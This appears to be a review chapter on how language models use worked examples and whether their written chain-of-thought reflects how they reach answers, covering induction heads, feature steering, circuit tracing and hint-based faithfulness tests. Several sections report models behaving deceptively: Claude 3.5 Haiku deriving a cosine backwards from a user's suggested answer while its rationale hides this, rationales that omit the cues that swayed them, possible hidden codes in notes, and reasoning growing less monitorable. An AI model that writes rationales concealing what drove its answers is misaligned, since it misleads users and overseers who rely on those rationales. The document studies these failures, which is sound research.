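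A head that behaves like an induction head may have little effect on what the model does. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others, with the same amount of computation, on text that also contained short snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. The snippets, meant to strengthen induction heads, made them appear two or three layers earlier at the two smaller sizes. But they did not consistently improve the models' use of examples in the prompt. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model did best when trained on ordinary text alone.

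Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is just one head in models this small. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
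| 0.13 billion | With repeated snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With repeated snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models with extra training in copying depended less on their strongest induction heads, perhaps because they had developed spare ones. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17% improvement. Still, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones in every case, including for models trained on two other kinds of snippet. The models did use their induction heads, but the strength of a head's copying pattern was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

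### Starting step-by-step work from inside

If the elicitation account is right, anything that makes a model start writing steps could replace a worked example, including a direct change to the model's internal activity. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*.

He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity at one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, while a single number in the model's original activity can mix many. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training problems, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to answer directly. They looked for the features whose activity at the first output token differed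 most between the two instructions, then boosted these features one at a time and kept those that improved the answers.

In the main test, the researchers prompted each model to answer without explanation and boosted the chosen features only while it produced its first token. One feature was enough for the two Llama models, while the Qwen models needed five and the Gemma models ten. The last column gives the gain from boosting as a share of the gain from the step-by-step instruction.

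| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, features boosted | Step-by-step instruction | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 102% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 71% |

Llama-3.1-8B normally began its output with a number or a dollar sign, as if about to give the answer. When He and colleagues boosted a single feature inside the model at the start of the output, the most likely first token became "Let", which often opens a worked solution. Boosting the same feature later in the output had little effect. Wang and Zhou had earlier found that PaLM-2 Large produced worked solutions when its output began with some less likely tokens, and He and colleagues identified an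 internal feature that makes such a token likely.

In the elicitation formula, the boost raised $r$, the share of questions on which the model writes out steps. The accuracy of those steps, $s$, had to come from the model, because the prompt contained no example to copy and told the model not to explain its answer. He et al. chose the features for their effect on GSM8K, so a gain there partly reflects that choice. But boosting the same features also raised scores on a set of logic puzzles, from 50.8% to 61.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.6% to 66.4% for Qwen3-0.6B.

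To test whether the features respond only to the style of a worked solution, such as sentences that begin with "First" and "Next", He and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem step by step in words of this kind, without doing any calculation, and then answer. The model's feature was even less active than when the model was told to answer directly. Instructions that do not mention steps, such as "Solve the problem carefully", did activate it.

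This makes it unlikely that the feature merely detects step-by-step wording. However, the control measured only the feature's activity, not how imitating the wording affects accuracy. The prompt also forbade calculation, so the feature might simply have responded to that ban.

He and colleagues also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step instruction. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its outputs became slightly longer. This suggests that the model needs some of these features to reason well. But suppressing 25 features throughout a run is a drastic change, and suppressing 25 unrelated features for comparison would show how much of the loss came from general damage to the model.

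The feature in Llama-3.1-8B explains little of the normal difference between prompts. Across 200 problems, its activity had a correlation of only 0.14 with whether the prompt asked for steps, and almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. Boosting the feature can start step-by-step work, but ordinary instructions may mostly work through other features. He and colleagues also used reasoning prompts with instructions and no exemplars. Their results show that the ability was present and that something other than text could trigger it, but no one has yet tested whether a worked example, such as the one about Leah's chocolates, would activate the same features.

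### Heads for recognising a task and for learning one

On the disambiguation account, exemplars help a model identify the task. Pan, Gao and colleagues had separated this from learning a new rule by changing the exemplars' labels. Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry out each process. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and seven classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and put eight exemplars in each prompt.

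Their method relies on how a model chooses its next token. Each token has its own direction, and the further a model's final list of numbers points in that direction, the more likely the token becomes. Let $a$ be what a head adds to the list, $w_y$ the direction for label $y$, and $y^*$ the correct label. Let $Pa$ be the part of $a$ that lies in the space formed by the label directions. Each head then gets two scores:

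$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'}) \text{ over wrong labels } y'}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

Suppose the two labels are "positive" and "negative", "positive" is correct, and the label directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that pushes by 3 towards each label has a recognition score of √18 ≈ 4.2 and a learning score of 0. It makes the labels more likely than other words, but does not favour either label. A head that pushes by 0.5 towards "positive" and by 0.5 away from "negative" has a recognition score of 0.7, but a learning score of 1/0.71 ≈ 1.4, the highest possible with these two labels.

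These scores only measure what the heads add, so the researchers also removed the top 3% of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that matched an available label dropped from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered that share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30% because the model chose the wrong label more often.

Experiments with altered exemplars supported the same division. Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the exemplar texts, which left no usable link between text and label. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference to accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still reduced it greatly. When they instead replaced labels such as "negative" with arbitrary tokens such as "0", removing the recognition heads mattered much less, but removing the learning heads still reduced accuracy.

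The result with arbitrary labels is the best evidence that the learning heads do learn from the exemplars, because nothing else in the prompt shows what "0" means. The same result suggests that the recognition heads are limited, since they seem to handle a particular set of familiar labels and other components must identify "0" and "1".

In a further test, the researchers saved the heads' outputs from prompts with examples and inserted them into prompts without any. In classification, the recognition heads' outputs alone restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. But when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, the learning heads' outputs improved the results more.

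Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. Removing induction heads affected the model similarly to removing recognition heads, and its answers were no longer among the available labels. A head that copies labels from examples can thus help the model identify the set of possible answers, so it is hard to count such a head as evidence for template copying and against task disambiguation.

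The study links disambiguation to specific heads in the model, but only in a narrow form. Recognising that the answer must be "positive" or "negative" is closer to recognising a format than to deciding whether Leah and her sister ate 15 chocolates each or between them. The tests did not measure how the heads combine evidence from several exemplars, so they neither support nor rule out the Bayesian version of the account. They also used mostly one-word labels and no rationales.

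### Ten steps in one short proof

*How to think step-by-step* examined written reasoning. The researchers gave Llama-2 7B six worked examples, then asked it questions about categories invented by Saparov and He. One question was whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. The researchers divided the written reasoning into ten subtasks, two for each sentence.

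| Sentence the model writes | Decision | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | Start with Max | Copy "lempus" from the question |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | Go on to lempuses | Copy "tumpuses" from the question |
| Max is a tumpus. | Return to Max | Infer "tumpus" |
| Tumpuses are bright. | Go on to tumpuses | Copy "bright" from the question |
| Max is bright. | Return to Max | Infer "bright" |

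The third sentence shows how inference differs from copying. The text already contains "Max is a lempus", so an induction head that promotes whatever followed "Max is a" earlier would promote "lempus" again. To write "tumpus", the model has to combine "Max is a lempus" with the sentence about lempuses in general.

The researchers found that the heads they had selected for inference could carry out all ten subtasks, including those for deciding and copying. They knocked out between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 heads, depending on the subtask, and the model still gave the right token in 88% to 100% of the cases it had solved before. Their explanation is that deciding and copying need parts of the procedure used for inference, in which the model first mixes information between related names, then searches the text for a match and copies what it finds.

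To find where the model links two names, researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations for those names whether the question relates them. The probe worked best on layers 10 to 15. It did about equally well when the prompt contained no worked examples, so the model was linking the names without having seen an example proof. This favours the elicitation account, in which examples draw out an ability the model already has. But a probe can only show that information is present, and the model may not use it.

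The model's behaviour changed around layer 16 of 32. The researchers converted each head's output directly into a token to see what it promoted. Before layer 16, the tokens mostly reflected general associations from training. After it, heads increasingly promoted tokens that fitted the prompt, and all the heads that wrote the answer to a subtask were in the later half. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the conversion step is normally applied after the final layer and may misread activity that later layers use.

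The researchers also traced where the attention heads that wrote answers got them, and found that the heads drew on several sources at once. The first sentences of the rationale had to come from the question or the exemplars, since the model had not yet written anything useful. When the model inferred that Max is a tumpus, it took the word both from the question and from the sentence about lempuses that it had just written. In a similar case that the researchers traced in full, four heads took the answer from the question and four took it from the rationale. The model's own sentences were therefore only one source of the answer, which affects how far a reader can trust a rationale.

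Some heads also took the right word from the exemplars, where it had a different role. For example, the exemplars and the question might both mention a gorpus but give different facts about it. This is the crudest form of template copying, and it would give the correct word only by luck. Fewer heads did this as the rationale went on, and most of them were in the first half of the network.

This is the most detailed account of what happens inside a model as it follows worked examples, but the routes are less certain than the knockout results. The researchers traced the routes without switching any of them off, so they do not know how much each one affected the answer. The model also did rather poorly on the task, writing a fully correct rationale and answer for only 35.9% of the questions about invented categories.

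### A copying circuit that learns to calculate

In very small networks, researchers can follow the computation almost completely. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained networks with two layers and one attention head per layer. One task, parity, was to say whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The networks wrote a running result after each digit, 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the results are 1, 1, 0, 1.

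Suppose the network has written 1, 1 and now needs the third result.

1. The head in the first layer finds the marker at the end of the input. From its position and the current position, the MLP in that layer works out that the third digit comes next.
2. The head in the second layer goes to the third digit, which is 1, and copies it to the current position.
3. The last result, also 1, is already there. The MLP in the second layer combines the two ones into an even count and writes 0.

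Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement of attention an iteration head. It retrieves the information used in the next step, whatever that step is. Only the last MLP has to implement the rule, so the same attention could be used to compute running totals or copy the input.

In one test, researchers trained a network only to copy its input, then froze everything except the second-layer MLP and retrained that MLP on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy. The attention heads, trained only on copying, worked equally well in a calculation the network had never done before.

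In both tasks, those heads find a digit and move it to where the network uses it. The tasks differ in what the network does with the digit next, so a researcher who looked only at those heads could not tell which task the network was doing.

### Tracing arithmetic in a commercial model

The same mixture of remembered and general parts appears in a much larger system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method called circuit tracing. They approximated the model with a more interpretable version made of features and graphed how those features influenced each other on a single prompt. They then checked important parts of the graph by boosting or suppressing features in the original model.

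When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the result, somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The nearest such number to 92 is 95, which is correct. (Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.)

Neither path can be classed simply as memory or inference. The fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 is memorised, much like an entry in a multiplication table, but Claude applied it to any two numbers with those last digits. The same features became active in quite different texts that required such a sum. This counts as rule-governed inference under the definition used for Leah's chocolates, because the procedure still works when the numbers and the setting change.

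In another prompt, the user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had worked it out and got 4. Claude cannot calculate a cosine like this without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gave 4, but the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.) On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which is easy to calculate, Claude worked forwards from the question.

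Claude took its answer to the cosine problem from the prompt, which resembles copying, but it also made a valid inference from that wrong premise. It divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5 to get the cosine, and would presumably have written a different cosine if the user had suggested a different answer. A reader with only the text would see three plausible lines in the usual order.

Evidence from other models is similarly mixed. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which early layers identify a connecting fact and later layers use it, even though the model writes no steps. It also describes models that took shortcuts, such as treating subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. Such shortcuts work on problems with a fixed layout but fail when the premises come in a different order.

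### Why a copying component does not settle the dispute

Finding an induction head at work doesn't show that a model only imitates its prompt. That conclusion would also require that a system built from copying components can only copy, and these studies count against that. Llama-2 7B mixed information between names and then used search and copying to infer that Max is a tumpus. Cabannes and colleagues' network used its copying heads to compute parity. Copying can be part of a calculation, as it is when a person adding two columns of figures copies digits from one place to another.

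The presence of copying heads doesn't show that a model is making inferences, either. The false induction heads use the same basic operation and make answers worse, and Llama-2 7B had heads that took words from exemplars where they meant something else. To understand a copying head's role, researchers have to find out what determines the token it selects. The head is part of an inference if changing a premise makes it copy a different and appropriate word, but the model is copying a template if the head selects whatever stood in the same place in the exemplar.

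These studies narrow the dispute but do not end it, because all of the mechanisms they describe could operate in a single model on a single prompt. Feature steering supports elicitation more directly than any prompt could, since it gives the model nothing to copy. The false induction heads confirm that models copy falsehoods through a mechanism that researchers can partly remove. The recognition heads show that a model can identify the kind of answer needed separately from choosing the answer.

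### What the methods can miss

A knockout can fail to reveal an important component, because other heads may take over the work of the one removed. *How to think step-by-step* cites earlier research on this effect and, for this reason, left the routes in Llama-2 7B switched on. The effect may also have occurred in Sabry and Belz's models with extra copying practice, since spare induction heads would explain why those models lost less from knockouts.

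The opposite mistake is also possible, because a large knockout can put the rest of the network in a state it was never trained for, and the model then fails for reasons unrelated to what the component normally does. Comparisons with random heads, like those of Sabry and Belz and of Yang and colleagues, help rule this out.

The clearest results come from the simplest cases. Cabannes and colleagues could explain nearly everything about a network with two attention heads. The study of Llama-2 7B largely left out the MLPs, which store much of a model's knowledge, and used invented categories partly so that stored facts would matter less. This excludes most real questions, including Leah's, which depends on the fact that eating chocolates leaves fewer of them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts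 they tried.

None of these studies traced how a model processes a rationale with invalid steps. Researchers could give an open model the cafeteria question twice, once after the valid version of Leah's rationale and once after the invalid one, and patch activity from one run into the other at the point where the model chooses between adding and subtracting. If the operation changed, the model would be taking it at least partly from the exemplar. If it stayed the same wherever they patched, the choice would more probably come from training, though backup components could also produce that result.

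## How far written reasoning can be trusted

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written rationale reflects the process that produced the answer. Readers usually have only the text, and they can't judge its faithfulness by how sensible it looks. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, and nothing in its rationale showed this.

Judging a rationale involves three separate questions: whether its steps are valid, whether the answer depends on them, and whether they omit something that drove the answer.

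### Three ways a rationale can fail

Suppose a model strictly copies Leah's rationale when it works on the cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought). It writes 23 + 20 = 43 and 43 − 6 = 37, and answers 37 because of those steps. The steps are invalid, but they accurately reflect how the model got its answer.

Suppose the model has already worked out the answer internally, by subtracting 20 from 23 and adding 6, before it writes anything. It then writes the same two steps and answers 9. The steps are valid and complete, but the model would have answered 9 whatever it wrote.

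A rationale can omit something that influenced the answer. In one ambiguous problem, Leah and her sister have 74 chocolates and "ate 15", and the user adds that the answer is probably 44. The model writes 15 + 15 = 30 and 74 − 30 = 44. The steps are valid if "ate 15" means 15 each, and the answer follows from them. But the user's remark made the model choose that reading, and the rationale doesn't mention the remark.

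The three accounts of why exemplars help have different implications for these questions.

| Account | Are the steps valid? | Does the answer depend on them? | What may go unmentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Template copying** | Only where the question or earlier training supplies the right content | Possibly; the copied layout puts results where the model can use them | The exemplars that supplied the form |
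| **Elicitation** | As often as the model's own ability allows | Yes, where the model fails if it answers at once | Whatever triggered the written steps |
| **Task disambiguation** | Yes, if the model can do the task it settled on, which may not be the one the user meant | Possibly | Whatever settled which task was meant |

Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how its steps relate to the answer. The accounts explain where the steps came from or why the model wrote them, so none of them by itself makes a rationale unfaithful. For example, a model can copy the layout of Leah's rationale, write 23 − 20 = 3, and use the 3 to reach 9. The rationale correctly shows how the model got 9, even though the layout is copied.

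An exemplar that the written reasoning doesn't mention matters more if it changed the answer. On the disambiguation account, an exemplar can change the answer, for example from 59 chocolates to 44.

### When the correct option is always A

The best-known experiment on unfaithful rationales appears in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question and wrote rationales supporting A without mentioning the pattern.

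The models behind that result are now old. A later study by some of the same researchers examines the effect more fully, though also in an old model. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with nine kinds of misleading feature, three of which involved exemplars. It measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed towards it. The table gives this increase in percentage points, before and after two kinds of further training.

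| Misleading exemplars | Original model | Ordinary further training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black square marks each correct answer, and then a wrong option in the new question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An exemplar gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The outcome of every bet matches its expected value, except in the new question | 34 | 33 | 25 |

Chua and colleagues also read 1,040 rationales that the original and retrained models gave for biased answers. For most of the nine features, no rationale mentioned the feature's influence. The original model mentioned it only when a user had suggested an answer or the prompt contained a wrong argument, and then in 4% of cases.

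Checking the logic would not always have exposed the bias. One question was about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. Without a misleading cue, the model wrote that spills reduce nutrients and chose A. With a cue towards B, it wrote that oil can break down and increase nutrients. On MMLU, 27.2% of the model's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the chosen answer.

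Consistency training pairs a prompt that contains a misleading cue with a rationale the model wrote for the same prompt without the cue. The training examples included only cues in which a user suggests an answer, but the training also reduced the influence of eight other kinds of cue by an average of 37%. The model's rationales became more faithful because the cues had less effect on its answers, not because it learned to mention them.

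These experiments show that the exemplars changed the answers and that the rationales didn't mention them. They do not show whether the model settled on an answer first and then justified it, or whether the cue distorted the reasoning steps and those steps led to the answer.

### Cutting a rationale short

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a rationale by changing the rationale. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples, only the instruction to think step by step. The researchers collected 100 rationales for each question, cut each one off after every sentence, and asked for an answer at each point. If the answer was the same from the start, the written steps probably did not affect it.

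In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One question was what percentage of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. Changing 24% to 20% in the reasoning changed the model's answer. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues give this as a case of choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.)

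The table shows the approximate share of answers that changed in each test, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Benchmark | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
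| MMLU (broad exam) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, rationales changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong. On HellaSwag, rationales lowered accuracy.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model might have corrected the inserted mistake and returned to its original answer, in which case it used the text carefully. Or it might have worked out the answer beforehand by the same steps it later wrote. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real process, and they treat each test as ruling out one kind of failure.

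In a further test, a string of dots in place of the rationale did not raise accuracy, so this model was not simply using the extra tokens for calculations it didn't write down. In another, a second model reworded the early part of the rationale and accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. In a separate test on addition, models depended less on their written steps when they were larger or the sums were easier, probably because a more capable model can answer an easy question without writing anything. A finding that a model relies on its rationales for school arithmetic may therefore not apply to its successor.

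### Whether a rationale has to mention the hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test for omissions to models trained to reason at length. In such tests, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Among the cases where the hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one, they count how many rationales acknowledge the hint. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found reinforcement learning made models more faithful at first, but not completely faithful.

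*Lie to Me* (2026), a larger comparison, covered 12 reasoning models and 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. By its main measure, the rationales were faithful in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates depend partly on how researchers score the text. A second scoring method raised the average to 82.6% and reversed the order of two related models. OLMo-3-7B rose from 56.9% to 80.2%, while the larger OLMo-3.1-32B fell from 81.0% to 71.9%. Small differences between models on such a test are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ.

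Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test that counts a rationale as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. They reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, where at least 80% of rationales omitted such a hint. But a rationale compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. In their view, a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

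To test whether rationales that didn't mention a hint still affected the answers, one experiment replaced each of them with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed. The figure reached 60% for one model when the hint was black squares beside the correct answers in the worked examples and beside one option in the new question. Those rationales had affected the answers even though they didn't mention the squares.

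They then measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the rationale. Let $x$ be the question alone and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the rationale the model writes without the hint and $c_h$ the one it writes with it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\quad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

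As a made-up example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original rationale raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but keeping the rationale the model wrote with it present raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the rationale, which may never mention the hint.

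When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets. When the hint was the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with a model taking the answer and justifying it afterwards.

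This is good evidence that such rationales influence the model's answer, though part of the indirect effect may be trivial. Lanham and colleagues noticed that models usually state their answer near the end of a rationale. A model that receives the text again can therefore copy the answer from its last lines.

The third argument is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ rationales would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They interpret the rise as a sign that the models left out the hint for lack of space.

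But for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, the chance of at least one mention must rise with the number of attempts. If a model mentions it in 10% of its rationales, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The curve therefore can't show whether a rationale omits the hint for lack of space or because the model mentions it only occasionally, and a reader normally sees only one rationale. For the black squares and the metadata, more attempts made little difference to how often the three small models mentioned the hint.

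The model that judged whether a rationale mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dependence tests using rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Much of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. The original test measures whether rationales omit the hint, while the reply shows that answers can depend on rationales that omit it. Which matters more depends on what the reader wants explained. The written steps may be enough to explain how the model got from its premises to its answer. But a rationale that omits the hint misleads a reader who wants to know why the model chose this answer over the one it would otherwise have given, because the hint is the main cause of that choice. Hint tests count only cases in which the hint changed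 the answer, so this second question arises in every case they count.

### Right answers after irrelevant steps

A rationale could also be useless as an explanation because its steps have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some networks also learned to write a trace before the path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores one cell at a time and favours cells with a low sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A program can check every step of such a trace.

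For one group of networks, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with a trace from a different maze. Each network trained on 500,000 problems.

| Training data | Correct paths | Fully valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths with correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The network trained on irrelevant traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces. With another method of generating mazes, it solved 95.4% of mazes of an unfamiliar type, against 62.1% for the network trained on correct traces. Fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, gave results largely consistent with these.

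In a mixed version of the experiment, swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping more of them eventually raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may explain the gain.

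Further training that rewarded only correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. This training raised one network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, even though the network had first been trained on correct traces. Developers often train reasoning models with rewards of this kind, so the models' answers can improve without their rationales improving.

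The standard for a valid trace was strict, since a trace with one illegal step in thousands of tokens failed. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the first network's correct answers did follow a valid trace. The 0% result is more informative, because a trace of a different maze cannot explain the path under any standard of validity. The experiment does not show how the irrelevant traces helped.

The result resembles the finding that models write valid steps after invalid exemplars, but training on irrelevant traces differs from prompting with invalid exemplars. Exemplars leave the weights unchanged, so the model keeps any procedure it learned earlier and can use it to write its own valid steps. The maze networks had no earlier procedure. Training adjusted their weights over hundreds of thousands of mazes until they could produce a correct path after an irrelevant trace, and they kept writing irrelevant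 traces.

Invalid exemplars are therefore evidence about where a model's ability comes from, while the maze result is evidence about whether its written reasoning is faithful. In the maze result, a network learned to give correct answers after text that does not explain them.

### Answers that form before the text reveals them

Boppana and colleagues tested how early a reasoning model forms its answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks, a corrected version of MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond. They tried to predict the final answer at many points in each rationale, using three methods. A probe used the model's internal activity, a second method interrupted the model and forced it to answer, and a monitor (another language model) used only the text written so far.

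On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could detect an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch between the probe's rate of improvement and the monitor's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with mismatches of 0.435 and 0.227.

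Written reasoning has been called "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding, although its answer is already settled. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the first word. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model first favoured an answer that was right for an older version. At its 38th step it considered the newer version, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

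The researchers also stopped the rationales once the probe was 95% confident and used its prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens, so most of those answers did not need the rest of the text. An early prediction alone would not prove this, since a probe might pick up a leaning that the model could still reverse.

According to the study's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, however, they made up 2.0% of steps in rationales where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Written changes of mind also did not consistently come before or after internal ones. On its own, a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore only weak evidence of real uncertainty.

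As in the earlier study by Lanham and colleagues, answers depended less on the written steps when the questions were easy for the model.

Some researchers argue that the text is the wrong place to look for reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) compares three hypotheses: that reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states, that it happens mainly in the visible text, and that most gains come from more computation. He prefers the first as a default, and tests interventions of each kind using matched amounts of computation.

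On a revised version of GSM8K, the best intervention on internal states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, Wang made a written search plan part of the task, and interventions on the text did best by 2.3 points. On harder mathematics, where much of the work is search, extra computation did best by 3.4 points. The evidence therefore supports internal states as the default explanation for ordinary problems, with exceptions that Wang accepts, but the margins are small.

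The first two hypotheses are also partly compatible, because internal states produce every token and a long calculation also depends on the tokens already written. This dependence doesn't mean that the tokens explain how the model reached its answer.

An answer can depend on written steps that don't show a reader how it was calculated. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that needs the term 42 might first write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It uses all of these to calculate 42, but they don't reveal the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads them. Its answer would depend completely on notes that a reader would misunderstand. No one has shown that ordinary rationales work like this, and the rewording test of Lanham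 and colleagues is evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing. But showing that an answer depends on the rationale isn't enough to rule out a hidden code.

Newer models may make the problem harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an observer was less able to detect problems by reading it.

### What a reader can do

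Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. They examined 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that about 21.7% explicitly relied on it to interpret what a model was doing, including in safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

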